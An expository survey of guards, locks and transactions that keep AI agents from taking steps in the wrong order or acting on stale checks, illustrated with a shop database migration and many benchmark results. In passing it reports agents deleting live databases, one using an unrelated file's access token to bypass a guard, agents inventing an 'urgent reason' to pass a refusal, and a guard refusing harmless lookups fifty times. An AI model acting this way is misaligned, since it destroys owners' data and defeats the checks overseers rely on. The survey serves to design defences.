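| Domain | GPT-5.4 mini, alone | With MENTOR | Claude Haiku 4.5, alone | With MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 62% | 77% | 64% | 72% |
| Treating patients in a fictional clinic | 49% | 63% | 58% | 72% |
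| Retail | 21% | 40% | 23% | 26% |
| Airline | 34% | 61% | 55% | 64% |

Every figure went up, but the standard errors are between 5 and 8 points, so Haiku's 3-point gain in retail could easily be chance. Its airline result improved only because the agent became more consistent from run to run. The average success rate of a single run was 67% with and without MENTOR.

Weak models gained the most from a guard, because stronger models already follow most of the rules without one. On the bank tasks of AgentOrca, the benchmark of written office procedures, Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0% to 76%, while Qwen3.6 rose from 82% to 90%. On the health care tasks, Qwen3.6 rose from 87% to 92%.

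### Why a bare refusal is often not enough

If a check only blocks the forbidden call, the agent's task remains unfinished. After the refusal, the model reads almost the same text as before plus an error message, so the same call may still be the model's most likely next output.

In the business-class task, AgentSpec correctly blocked the forbidden request in 13 of 20 runs but didn't suggest an alternative, and five runs ended without any flight. DynaGuard gives a reason for each refusal, but its input includes only the calls that ran, not those it has already blocked. On another booking task, it blocked 50 calls in a row by the model Gemma 4, including harmless lookups. Each time, the reason given was that the agent first had to get the user's confirmation, which the manual required only for certain actions. The agent cycled through the same three calls until it reached its limit. Reddy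 and colleagues saw a similar loop on one airline task, which failed in all five runs although their gate had blocked the call it was supposed to block.

In MENTOR's tests on company operations, all four open-weight agents did worse with DynaGuard than with no guard. Qwen3's single-run score, for instance, fell from 62% to 34%. AgentSpec, using rules translated by MENTOR's method, raised Qwen3.6 from 72% to 84%, ahead of MENTOR's 79%. So advice doesn't always matter, perhaps because a strong model can often work out the missing step alone. These comparisons come from researchers with a competing system.

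Mou and colleagues provide better evidence for advice. They kept the judge the same and changed only how much of its output the agent saw. When the agent saw only a safety rating, attackers who had planted instructions in its data succeeded in 26% of cases, and the agent completed 52% of its legitimate tasks. When it saw the judge's full explanation, attackers succeeded in 7% of cases and the agent completed 58% of its tasks. The study tested attacks rather than wrong-order steps, but the agent faces much the same problem after a refusal.

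Advice can also fail or backfire. Llama 3.1 often ignored MENTOR's advice. In one task, the model had to check a clinic's stock before giving a patient food. When it skipped the check, MENTOR blocked the call and named the missing step, but the model tried to give the food again. For such models, a stronger version of MENTOR changes token probabilities as the model writes. It sets the probability to zero for tokens that lead only to forbidden calls and raises it for useful tokens. With this version, Llama checked the stock and then treated the patient.

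A badly worded refusal can show an agent how to get around the rule. The airline tool in the travel example rejected business-class requests with a message that an urgent reason was required, and agents without a guard often invented one. A refusal should therefore name a step the agent can honestly take, and the check should get its facts from a source the agent can't write to.

### What a guarantee depends on

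A supporter of precondition checks might claim that they prevent all wrong-order harm. The argument needs five premises:

1. Every call passes through the check.
2. Somebody has written a rule for every order that can do harm.
3. Each rule is right.
4. The earlier step succeeded and did not merely run.
5. Nothing relevant has changed since that step.

If all five premises are true, the conclusion follows, because no step can run before its conditions hold. But each premise can be false in practice.

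#### Calls that never reach the check

Kang and colleagues prove a small theorem about the first premise. Let *D* be the set of all first violations an agent could commit, and *C* the set of those at which the check runs before the action takes effect. An ideal check keeps every run within the rules if and only if *C* = *D*, because the agent can commit any violation missing from *C* unchecked, and if none is missing, the check stops every violation at the first attempt.

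Real guards often leave such gaps on purpose. Reddy and colleagues' gates let a call through if they crash, so that a bug doesn't stop legitimate work. PolicyGuide intercepts a forbidden change once and then switches off until the user's next message, so an agent that immediately repeats the call gets through. After 25 calls in the MANTRA tests, MENTOR no longer prevented agents from ending a task with open duties. An agent may also bypass a guard. The PocketOS agent used an access token from an unrelated file, and a check built into the shop's `delete_table` wouldn't stop a deletion sent straight to the hosting company.

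A guard that checks only state-changing calls misses ordering violations elsewhere. In phone support, many ordering rules concern what the agent tells the customer, such as diagnosing a fault before suggesting a repair. Kang and colleagues had two people write down the required order of events for these tasks, then measured how often a run both reached the right result and followed that order. The agent alone did both in 17.5% of runs, compared with 13.1% with a guard that checked only state-changing calls and 56.2% with PolicyGuide.

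The check is best placed where the agent can't avoid it. The database can refuse the deletion whichever program sends it, and the agent can be given credentials that don't allow it to delete anything directly. The deletion can also be blocked by default if the check crashes. A bug in the check may then halt a migration, but for a deletion that is usually a good tradeoff for the shop, since deleting the old table can wait until morning.

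#### Rules that nobody wrote

Leaving out a single rule in the shop's migration allowed 15 harmful step orders. Language models can help to write rules, but they leave gaps too. In the AgentSpec experiments, Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, write rules for household robots. The rules were correct for 96% of the actions they flagged as hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. Newer models probably do better, but no model can extract a rule that the manual doesn't contain.

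A supporter of precondition checks can answer that the rules don't have to list every bad sequence. The check can refuse every state-changing call that no rule explicitly permits, and pass unfamiliar ones to a person. A forgotten rule then causes an interruption instead of a loss. Rules about effects, such as never destroying anything that belongs to the live site, also cover sequences that nobody imagined, like the one at DataTalks.Club. But an agent that keeps asking for permission saves its owner little work, and somebody still has to decide which effects matter.

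#### Rules that are wrong

The "before" rule written for Agent-C above requires a sound live check before any deletion, but it doesn't tie the check to the table being deleted. After one successful check of the orders, the agent could delete the customers table, and Agent-C would still report 100% compliance. MENTOR avoids this mistake by having a separate rule for each route. An engineer using Agent-C can avoid it by adding a condition that links the check's argument to the deletion's.

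Rules can also be too strict. Reddy and colleagues considered a gate meant to stop agents from charging the wrong price for baggage, but 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were part of the correct solution. Another gate, which refused ineligible cancellations, was right all 161 times it blocked a call and accounted for nearly all of the improvement. An overly strict rule doesn't directly cause wrong-order harm, but a mistaken refusal in the middle of a migration could leave the shop with two half-finished tables.

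The gate that made agents read a record before changing it was right in 70 of 90 blocks. This probably understates how accurately it caught ordering mistakes, because Reddy and colleagues counted a block as wrong if the correct solution contained the same change, even when the agent had not yet read the record. But removing the gate slightly raised the success rate, so on these tasks it may have improved safety but did not measurably improve success.

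Engineers can find many such faults by testing the rules on traces already known to be good or bad, and by reviewing what each rule blocks. MENTOR's translation loop automates the testing. But the model that writes the rules and the model that labels the test traces work from the same manual, so if both misinterpret an ambiguous sentence in the same way, the program will report no disagreement. Anand and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the two is evidence but not proof. A person who knows the system should read the final version of the few rules that protect something irreplaceable.

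#### Steps that ran but did not succeed

A failed restore satisfies a rule that checks only whether the agent called `restore_backup`, so the rule has to check the result too. Requiring the correct result is safer than excluding a list of known error messages. Kamath and colleagues' identity rule excludes the result "user not found", but that condition alone would accept any other failure, such as a timeout. The rule also requires the result to match the owner of the order, which Agent-C looks up in the company's own records.

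Results in free text are harder to check because something has to interpret them. MENTOR uses another language model for this, and the agent's success depended heavily on that model's quality. With GPT-4.1 interpreting the results, the agent Qwen3 solved 80% of the clinic tasks in all three runs. With five open-weight models in that role, the figure was between 2% and 7%. It was 68% with a small model that Anand and colleagues had trained for the job, so the interpreting model doesn't need to be large, but it does need to be tested.

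Even a clear report of success can be false. While testing MENTOR on SOP-Bench, another benchmark of written procedures, Anand and colleagues noticed that its simulated tool for registering patients always returned the correct record, whatever the agent had entered. In 68% of the supposedly successful runs by Qwen3 without a guard, the agent had registered a patient with details that contradicted its own earlier lookups, and a rule that waited for "registration successful" would have accepted all of these registrations.

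The strongest response is to check the state directly instead of relying on the tool's message. Before the deletion, the check could count the orders in both tables. What the agent or the tool had reported would then matter little, although equal row counts don't guarantee that the tables have the same contents.

Even a direct query shows the state of the database only at the moment it runs. Kamath and colleagues assume that no other process changes the data while the agent works, but this is rarely true for a shop that takes orders all day.

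## Checks that no longer hold when the agent acts

An agent can take every step in the right order and still do harm, because the state it checked may change before it acts. Security engineers call this gap between checking and acting "time of check to time of use". A check is stale if its result was true when the agent obtained it but is no longer true when the agent acts on it.

Suppose a colleague at the shop enters phone orders with an old script. Nobody has updated it, so it still writes to `orders_old`.

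| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:20 | The agent restores the backup and verifies it. |
| 11:00 | The agent migrates the live database. |
| 11:10 | The live check compares both tables and finds every order in the new one. |
| 11:11 | The colleague's script adds twelve phone orders to the old table. |
| 11:12 | The agent deletes the old table. |

The shop has lost the twelve orders, which arrived too late for both the backup and the migration. If the colleague had run the script at 10:45, the migration would have copied them. At 11:05, the live check would have found them missing.

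The trace shows nothing wrong. The live check succeeded before the deletion, so the agent obeyed every ordering rule, and Agent-C would have allowed the call. The precondition "the live result has passed its check" is still true, because it describes a past event, but the new table no longer contains every order in the old one. Reordering can't bring the check closer to the deletion, because the check already comes directly before it. Reordering could even widen the gap, since the rules let the agent email customers between the two steps, which leaves more time for the check to go stale.

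A script can compare two tables and delete one almost immediately, but an agent first has to read the result and generate its next call. In *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, Xu (2026) measured the delay between screenshot and action for an agent controlling a desktop computer. Over ten tasks, the delay averaged 6.51 seconds and reached 13.23 seconds. If a person has to approve the step, the delay can last hours.

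### Who or what changes the state

Often another person or program invalidates the check just by doing its own work. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a job scheduler. They tested whether actions that were acceptable when approved were still acceptable eight simulator steps later. Without any attacker, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the approvals had expired, depending on the system. A fixed rule gave these approvals, so the figures measure only ageing, not a language model's misjudgements.

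Their remedy gives each approval an estimated lifetime, which is roughly the distance from the safety limit divided by the recent change per step. If a network may lose at most 10% of its packets, currently loses 6%, and has been moving by about one percentage point per step, the approval lasts four steps. After that, the system falls back on another action. This cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. The method suits quantities that change gradually, but not sudden changes like the twelve phone orders, which arrive all at once without warning.

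An attacker can time the change, for example by altering a web page while an agent is still planning its click. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, surveyed 39 papers and found only two devoted to the gap between check and use. Rashidi also likens the gap to a flaw, since patched, that let Claude Code run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project. That flaw is better described as late permission, because the code could run before the user had given any answer that could become outdated.

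An agent can also invalidate its own check. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) compares 17 ways of making coding agents verify their work. In one task, Kimi-K2.7-Code had to set up a server that publishes two branches of a project as web pages. It built the server, tested the whole workflow and declared the task done. The surrounding software then reopened the task and prompted the agent for a run under realistic conditions. In its new tests, the agent pushed test text to the published branches and left it there, and the final result failed. In a run without this prompt, the same model also tested its server but restored the required text afterwards, and passed.

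The grader checked only the final state, so we can't be certain that the work would have passed before the extra tests. The same request to recheck raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average across seven models, although it lowered Kimi's by 7.1, so this case doesn't show that rechecking is usually harmful. Rechecking is dangerous when the tests change the work being tested. An agent can run such tests on a copy, or a separate checker can review the work without permission to change it, as Zhang and colleagues recommend.

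An agent's own changes are the easiest to guard against because its trace records them, whereas the colleague's script leaves no entry there. A precondition check can treat the live check as expired whenever the agent has since written to either table. Agents don't reliably renew their checks unprompted. In the same experiments, only 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited files were followed by a recognised check before the next edit or the end of the run.

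### Three countermeasures on 66 tasks

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, made an early attempt to measure the problem for agents. They took 66 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office software, keeping those that needed at least two tool calls and weren't about planted instructions. They read the correct sequence of calls for each task and judged that 56 tasks contained a possible gap, where one call reads something and a later call assumes it hasn't changed. They assigned these labels by hand, so the count doesn't show that 56 attacks succeeded.

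They tested three countermeasures with GPT-4o:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage plans with a gap reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring the sequence of calls** meant having GPT-4o label risky pairs of tools in advance, then stopping the agent when it was about to complete such a pair. The monitor caught 25% of the vulnerable sequences in AgentDojo's reference solutions and 14% of those the agent produced itself.
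- **Fusing tools** turned a risky pair into one tool that makes both calls without returning to the model in between. In the Slack tasks, the average time between the calls fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three combined, the share of executed trajectories containing a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. If these are percentages of the 66 tasks, the drop is about three tasks. The initial 12% is also far below the 55 vulnerable plans, and the results section contains no explanation for the difference.

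Tool fusing is the most useful of the three because it removes the model's thinking time, the largest part of the gap. Someone has to write the decision into code, which is easy for "delete if the comparison is sound" but hard for "reply if the message seems urgent". Lilienthal and Hong call the fused calls atomic, meaning indivisible, but another program can still write during the remaining 0.07 seconds unless the fused tool also blocks such writes.

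### Checking again just before acting

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open-source browser agents on nine specially built pages and five real websites. One page offers a $500 plane ticket that the agent should buy only if it costs at most $600, but the price rises to $700 while the agent plans. On other pages, a pop-up covers the button the agent is about to click, or a one-time password expires.

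Every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Three agents that select page elements by identifier instead of screen position handled pop-ups and moving advertisements, but they, like the other agents, bought the overpriced ticket.

A warning in the prompt made no difference. Jiang and colleagues then added software that recorded changes to the page while the agent was planning and cancelled the action if it found any. They tested this on one agent, running each case ten times, and the number of cases with a failure fell from 14 to none.

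About 0.13 seconds still separated the last check from the click. Suppose planning takes between *a* and *b* seconds, with every duration equally likely, and a gap of *w* seconds remains. An attacker who has to pick the moment of the change in advance then succeeds with a probability of at most

*w* / (*b* − *a*)

With planning times of 10 to 15 seconds, the chance that the change lands in the gap between the second check and the action is 0.13 / 5, or 2.6%. In two series of 1,000 real attempts, this happened twice in one and three times in the other. The second check can raise false alarms, because many pages constantly refresh their advertisements and each refresh may cancel a harmless click. It also misses changes to anything it doesn't inspect. Xu found that comparing screenshots caught visible changes but almost none that left the screen looking the same.

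A second check can miss a change that happens between the check and the write. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested this on the database PostgreSQL with sixteen kinds of operation, such as deleting a file or granting someone access. When they forced a change into that gap, the second check prevented no unsafe writes. Unsafe writes occurred in 45.5% of trials with or without it, which was every trial in which the action had become unsafe. When other programs made their changes at random moments, at most 0.2% of writes were unsafe with the second check. Without any check, 66% were unsafe in one of those runs.

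A second check protects well against accidental changes but poorly against any change that reliably lands between that check and the action. A third check wouldn't solve this, because something can change after it too. To close the gap, the check and the action must appear to every other writer as a single operation.

### Locks and conditional writes

A lock reserves a resource so that others have to wait. The shop's `delete_table` tool could lock the old table against writes, compare the two tables, delete the old one and release the lock. If the colleague's script runs before the lock is taken, the comparison finds twelve orders missing and the tool does not delete the old table. If the script runs after the lock is taken, it waits and then gets an error because the table no longer exists. The colleague still has the orders and can enter them elsewhere.

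Waiting does little harm here because the website already uses the new table. Locking the new table for the same time could stop sales. If the agent takes the lock and then spends ten seconds generating its next call, everybody waits for the model, and if the agent crashes, they may wait much longer. A tool that takes the lock after the model has generated its call avoids this. Locking earlier may be better when several agents compete for the same data. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) recommends locking before the read if a wasted model call is worse than a missed chance to collaborate, since an agent that can't get the lock gives up before calling the model.

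A conditional write avoids most of the waiting. Each record has a version number that goes up with every change. The agent reads version 17 and asks the database to write only if the record is still at that version. The database compares and writes in one operation, known as compare-and-swap, so nothing can change in between. If another write has raised the version to 18, the agent's write fails and it has to read the record again.

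The version number shows that something changed, but not whether the change matters. A colleague who corrects a spelling mistake blocks the write just as surely as one who revokes an approval. The condition can instead state the facts that make the action safe, such as "still approved and not yet deleted". Zheng and colleagues compared the options, with changes forced into the gap wherever the safeguard left one:

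| Safeguard | Unsafe writes, all trials | Harmless changes that blocked the write | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 0% | 0.22 ms |
| Second check, then an ordinary write | 45.5% | 0% | 0.30 ms |
| Write only if the version is unchanged | 0% | 80% | 0.10 ms |
| Write only if the stated facts hold | 0% | 0% | 0.19 ms |
| Lock the row, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 0.52 ms |

All these times are negligible next to the seconds a model takes, so the main drawbacks are blocked work and the effort of writing the conditions.

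The software around the agent, not the model, should supply the version number. In a replay of actions proposed by three small open-weight models, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes when the model supplied the number, and none did when the software had recorded it. In 43.7% of its proposals, one of the models, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If the wrong number happens to match the record's new version, the write goes through.

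A condition must also cover everything that the decision depends on. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that their stated facts didn't mention, and all five got through. The version check stopped three but missed two in which the change was in another table. In one, the agent deletes a file while another program is adding a reference to it. Allowing the deletion only if the file had no references caught references already saved, but when the two operations overlapped, the file was still deleted in all 100 trials. Making both programs take the same lock first reduced that number to zero and added about 0.2 milliseconds to the typical deletion. This lock works only if every program that adds references uses it.

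Reads are harder to cover than writes. An agent may change one part of a shared document because of what it read in another part, and a version number on the first part doesn't show whether the second has changed. *S-Bus* (2026) uses each agent's web requests to reconstruct what it has read. But *CoAgent* (2026) notes that 74% of the reads in one set of coding tasks never appeared in those requests.

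After a failed write, an agent needs current information, or it may retry an unsafe write. In Zheng and colleagues' replay, agents that were told only that the version had changed, and saw a possibly outdated copy of the data, retried the unsafe write in 48.2% of cases. Agents that saw the current data and the condition that had failed did so in 1.6%. The file system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) returns the new contents and the differences, and briefly reserves the file so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

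### When the service offers no conditional write

Some services offer a version check under another name. Web services may accept an `If-Match` header, which makes a request succeed only if the version hasn't changed. Kubernetes, which manages programs across many servers, has a field called `resourceVersion`, and Amazon's database DynamoDB has condition expressions. SQL's command for deleting a whole table doesn't accept a version number, so the shop needs a lock.

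Browsers have no such check for clicks. Jiang and colleagues propose letting an agent submit an action with a condition, such as the button's identity and position. The browser would click only if the condition still held. They also suggest briefly freezing a small part of the page. Until browsers support something like this, an agent can only keep the time between checking and clicking short and inspect the page afterward. A language model can judge whether the outcome matches the intention, but its judgment varies from run to run and every step needs an extra model call. This check also comes after the click, so it helps only if someone can still undo the damage.

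The same problem occurs when the permission is in one system and the data in another, because the database can't make its write conditional on a record it doesn't hold. When Zheng and colleagues checked permission in a separate service and then wrote to the database, every revocation that arrived between the two steps came too late, making 9.1% of all writes unsafe. They suggest giving the agent a token for the decision, which the system validates as part of the write.

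If the shop's database host offered neither locks nor conditions, the shop could still control which programs write to the database. It could withdraw the old script's permission to change `orders_old`, wait for running jobs to finish, and only then run the live check and delete the table. That takes longer than a lock and depends on finding every program that uses the old table, including the one nobody has updated.

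## Transactions that hold effects back until a plan is complete

Locks and conditional writes protect one step at a time, while a transaction covers a group of steps. Its changes are provisional until a commit makes them all final together, and a rollback before the commit returns the database to its earlier state. Inside a transaction, the shop's agent could delete the old table, discover that forty orders are missing from the new one, and roll back to restore the old table.

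### Four properties, and the actions that nobody can undo

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) traces the idea of a transaction to contract law. Two parties may negotiate for weeks without obligation until a signature binds them both at once. Similarly, a minister pronounces a couple married only after both have said "I do". Gray names three properties of a transaction (atomicity, consistency and durability) and describes a fourth, isolation, without naming it. Engineers now abbreviate the four as ACID.

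| Property | Meaning | In the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All of the changes take effect, or none do | The shop never ends up with the old table gone and the new one half full |
| Consistency | The changes lead from one permitted state to another | Every order still belongs to a customer, if the shop has declared that rule |
| Isolation | Other programs don't see unfinished changes | The website never reads a half-copied table |
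| Durability | Committed changes survive a crash | After the commit, neither a power cut nor a rollback brings the old table back |

Atomicity and isolation make the order of steps matter less. If nobody outside the transaction can see the intermediate states and a rollback can erase them all, a step in the wrong place does no lasting harm. Durability makes order matter at the commit, because rollback is impossible afterward. Any step that might reveal a reason to roll back has to come before it. Consistency depends only on the result, however the agent reached it, but the database can enforce only the rules that somebody has declared.

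To make a rollback possible, the database keeps a log of the old and new value of everything it changes. It undoes the changes by working backward through the log and restoring the old values. Gray compares the log to the string that Theseus unrolled in the Labyrinth and followed back out. A rollback can't reverse effects the transaction has already had outside the database.

Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it once it is done, such as a cash dispenser paying out money. Ordinary database changes are "protected", because the system can and must undo them if the transaction fails. Changes to scratch files are "unprotected", because undoing them makes no difference.

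A real action, such as making a payout or emailing customers, has to wait until the transaction commits. Until then, the system only records the action in its log as work to be done. Each deferred action has a number, so a system that crashes and restarts can recognise the actions it has already carried out.

### The migration, rule by rule

Suppose the shop's agent runs its migration inside a database transaction. The six ordering rules change as follows:

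| Without a transaction | With a transaction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Backup before verification | Unchanged | Without a backup there is nothing to restore |
| Verification before migration | Verification before commit | A rollback can undo the migration until the commit, and only the backup can help afterwards |
| Test before migration | Test before commit | A migration that fails halfway leaves nothing behind |
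| Migration before live check | Unchanged | The check reads the new table |
| Live check before deletion | Live check before commit | A rollback restores the old table |
| Live check before email | Commit before email | A rollback can't unsend an email |

The transaction also makes a seventh rule necessary, "migration before deletion". This order used to follow from two other rules, which put the migration before the live check and the live check before the deletion. The live check no longer has to come before the deletion, so the plan now needs a separate rule. Each step in a transaction works on the data as earlier steps left it, so if the deletion runs first, the migration has no rows to copy. The migration then fails and the agent rolls back, so the shop loses time but no data.

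The live check still works best before the deletion, because if the agent deletes the old table first, the comparison can't run and the agent has to roll back and start again. The cruder check for gaps in the order numbers would work before or after the deletion.

A transaction also protects the shop when somebody forgets a rule. Without a transaction, leaving out "live check before deletion" permitted fifteen harmful orders. If a transaction opens before the first step and can commit only after every step except the email has succeeded, none of those fifteen orders loses any data. With the cruder check, three of them complete the migration. In the other twelve, the deletion comes before the migration and the attempt ends in a rollback.

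The remaining danger is that the agent commits before running the live check, so the check again comes too late. The shop should therefore have software issue the commit after a successful check, or put a precondition check in front of the agent's commit tool.

The agent's tools also have to share one open transaction across several calls, because many database programs commit every command automatically by default. PostgreSQL can roll back the deletion of a table, but MySQL commits the open transaction as soon as it receives such a command. A transaction covers only what happens inside the database. At DataTalks.Club and PocketOS, the agents deleted the database server or the disk underneath it, and no database transaction could have restored either.

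### Committing the wrong plan intact

If the plan contains no live check, the shop still loses forty orders even though the transaction works correctly. Every command succeeds and every remaining order belongs to a customer, so the database commits.

*Mnemosyne* (Chang and Geng, 2026) illustrates the problem with a family's Thanksgiving. The father is supposed to land in Boston and pick up Grandma on the way home. His flight is delayed, so an agent reschedules the afternoon. The new schedule assumes off-peak driving times during rush hour and leaves out picking up Grandma. The schedule is well formed, so an ordinary transaction system would commit it.

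Chang and Geng's remedy is a program that tests every proposed change against declared rules before it can commit. One rule is that an accepted obligation, such as collecting Grandma, can't silently disappear. They prove that no model, however bad, can then commit a change that breaks the rules. As with precondition checks, this protects the family only if every change goes through the program and the rules cover the hazard.

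Another way to catch a wrong plan is to compare its changes with an expected result. The system in *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) commits an operation only after checking that its actual changes match the approved outcome. In tests on twelve business tasks, it rejected the mismatches in all 39 combinations of task and fault, three times each, and let every clean run commit. The researchers had specified the approved outcomes before the runs. The shop could do the same for its migration ("the new table contains every order in the old one"), but it would struggle to do so for a request like "tidy up the database".

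### Atomix: transactions around any tool

A database can hold back only its own changes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to every tool an agent calls. In the paper's example, an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car, then emails a confirmation. Agent software commonly treats an effect as final when the tool returns. If the email goes out and the flight then falls through, the traveller has a confirmation for a trip that won't happen.

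Atomix puts an adapter in front of each tool. This is a short piece of code, about 17 lines on average, that names the resources a call touches and assigns its effect to a class. The three main classes are:

| Class | Example | When the agent calls the tool | At commit | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | The call runs at once | The effect stands | A compensating action cancels it where possible |
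| Bufferable | Writing a local file | The call waits | The call runs | Atomix discards the call |
| Irreversible | Email | The call waits | The call runs | Atomix discards the call |

When a call has to wait, the agent gets a message that Atomix has queued it, and carries on.

If the shop labeled `delete_table` as irreversible, Atomix would handle a premature deletion better than the database transaction does. Suppose the agent calls `delete_table` before the live check. Atomix queues the deletion and leaves the old table in place, so the check can compare both tables. The deletion then runs after the check, even though the agent requested it first. This helps only if a failed check can stop the commit.

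#### Sealing and frontiers

While a transaction is open, Atomix records what the agent reads and which effects it requests. The orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents, seals the transaction once all its calls have returned. Any addition after that aborts the whole transaction. The seal fixes the list of resources that Atomix has to examine before the commit.

That examination matters when several agents share resources. Atomix gives its transactions rising numbers called epochs, and it keeps a marker called a frontier for each resource *r*. The orchestrator may move frontier(*r*) up to *e* only when every transaction that touches *r* and has an epoch below *e* has committed or aborted. A sealed transaction *T* may commit only if

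frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change

where *e*(*T*) is the highest epoch recorded in *T*.

Suppose the shop's migration has epoch 7 and touches the orders database, where another agent is still correcting delivery addresses in a transaction with epoch 5. The frontier for the orders can't rise above 5, which is below 7, so the migration waits. Once the address corrections are finished, and if no transaction with epoch 6 touches the orders, the orchestrator can move the frontier to 7 and the migration may commit. The condition uses "below *e*" because otherwise the migration would have to wait for itself.

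A slow job on the shop's product photos wouldn't delay the migration, because the photos have their own frontier. In a simulation with 64 agents working on separate resources, tasks waited 2.4 seconds on average with a single lock for everything, and not at all with separate frontiers.

Frontiers order whole transactions but don't track the steps inside the shop's plan, so an unchecked migration can pass them. Atomix then checks for stale reads before running the pre-commit hook, an optional function that an engineer can write to test the sealed transaction and veto it. The rule "no commit without a successful live check" belongs in this hook. When Mohammadi and colleagues submitted 22 transactions with invalid content, Atomix committed all 22 without a hook and none with a suitable one.

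#### What the experiments tested

In the main experiments, Mohammadi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 work on retail tasks from τ-bench and made tool calls fail at random, for instance by returning an error after the call had already taken effect. A run counted as a clean success if the agent completed the task and left no duplicates or leftovers.

| Method | No faults (10 tasks) | 10% of calls fail (30 tasks) | 30% of calls fail (30 tasks) |
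|---|---|---|---|
| Atomix | 60% | 73% | 57% |
| Checkpoint replay | 60% | 63% | 53% |
| Six other methods, including no protection | 50–60% | 23–40% | 0–7% |

Checkpoint replay restores the agent's saved state after a fault and runs the steps again. At the highest fault rate, it finished one fewer task than Atomix. In a larger comparison, with 114 runs each and 10% of calls failing, Atomix scored 59% and checkpoint replay 54%, a difference that could also be due to chance.

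Atomix's lead over the other methods is large but depends on how the faults arrive. When they came in bursts of three, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix reached 67%, compared with 60% for an agent with no protection. The agent also failed four of ten tasks when no tool failed, and better fault handling can't prevent those failures.

Atomix prevented unwanted emails more reliably than checkpoint replay. In 500 trials, an agent requested an email inside a transaction that then aborted for one of five reasons, such as a tool failure or a timeout. Atomix sent none of these emails, and it delivered all 500 in a control test with valid transactions. Checkpoint replay sent 200, because rerunning the steps sent them again. A system that relied on compensating actions sent 400. Two other methods also sent none, but they needed roughly two to three times as much code per tool.

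Some of these experiments injected tool faults and others had several agents compete for the same orders, but none gave an agent a wrongly ordered plan. The email trials come closest, because an agent that emails customers before a step that fails is in the same position as the agent in an aborted transaction. These trials are good evidence that holding an email back works when a later step visibly fails. When every call succeeds but the plan is still wrong, the hook has to provide the protection.

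#### What Atomix takes for granted

Atomix can hold only calls that go through an adapter, and it relies on the adapter's labels. When Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately gave the email tool the wrong class, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out. Adapters that named too few resources led to 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Atomix also relies on the orchestrator to move frontiers at the right time. When the orchestrator moved one too early, transactions committed out of order in all 200 trials. The prototype runs in a single process, and Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that it would avoid duplicates or losses if one of several machines crashed.

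A transaction with two irreversible effects can also be left half finished. Suppose the shop's agent has to email the customers and pay a contractor. Atomix releases the calls one after the other, so the payment may fail after the email has gone. Atomix then retries the payment a few times and, if it still fails, stops and records which effects went through.

Databases solve this with two-phase commit, which Gray compares to a wedding. A coordinator asks all participants whether they are ready. A participant that answers yes gives up its right to back out, and the coordinator announces the commit only when all have agreed. An agent's plan could use this protocol only if the mail server and the bank both supported it, and ordinary mail servers don't.

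### Looking at the whole set of changes before release

Holding effects back also makes it possible to inspect them together. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that applies an agent's file changes to a shadow copy and collects its outgoing messages in an outbox. Before the commit, the system checks the whole set against fixed rules. In one test, a cleanup command stays inside the folder where the agent may work, so checking the command alone finds nothing wrong. The shadow copy shows how many files the command would delete, and Cordon aborts because the number exceeds a limit.

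A limit like this might have saved the developer whose cleanup followed links into the live files, but only if the shadow copy had included the linked folders.

In 45 workflows designed to be risky, Cordon stopped the harmful effect every time, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. Chen and colleagues built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon examines, so this shows that the rules work on the cases they were written for. In another 15 trials, a step failed and Cordon rolled it back, and the agent could always resume its work. It never could after the usual reset command in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, because the command left untracked files behind. Chen and colleagues promise a rollback only for local files and settings that Cordon controls. Once a message has left the outbox, Cordon can at most keep the records needed to deal with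 the consequences.

### Can a model's confidence guarantee anything?

In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), Sun, Wang and Li go further and redefine the four properties for agents:

| Property | Redefined for agents |
|---|---|
| Semantic atomicity | A sequence of model outputs, tool calls and other actions counts as one unit. Its effects become visible only if the required steps and validations succeed |
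| Semantic consistency | The agent may take a different route on each run, but the committed result must fit the task and the evidence |
| Semantic isolation | Agents working at the same time may share information but must not invalidate each other's work |
| Semantic durability | Results, evidence and recovery data outlast the text that the model currently has in view |

One data analysis agent built this way works in cycles of exploring the data, running code and validating the result. If validation fails, the agent discards the attempt, including the changed files and its own record of the failed steps, and tries again, up to two times.

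Validation uses error messages, a language model's comments, and a measure of confidence. For an output of *n* tokens, where *pᵢ* is the probability that a model assigns to the *i*th token given the text before it, the confidence is

exp( (1/*n*) · Σ log *pᵢ* )

Confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 give about 0.71. The software calculates it for the important parts of the code twice, once with the evidence from the exploration and once without. If the evidence makes too little difference, the code probably isn't based on it, and the agent has to try again. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, supplies the probabilities because the interfaces to the main models don't expose them.

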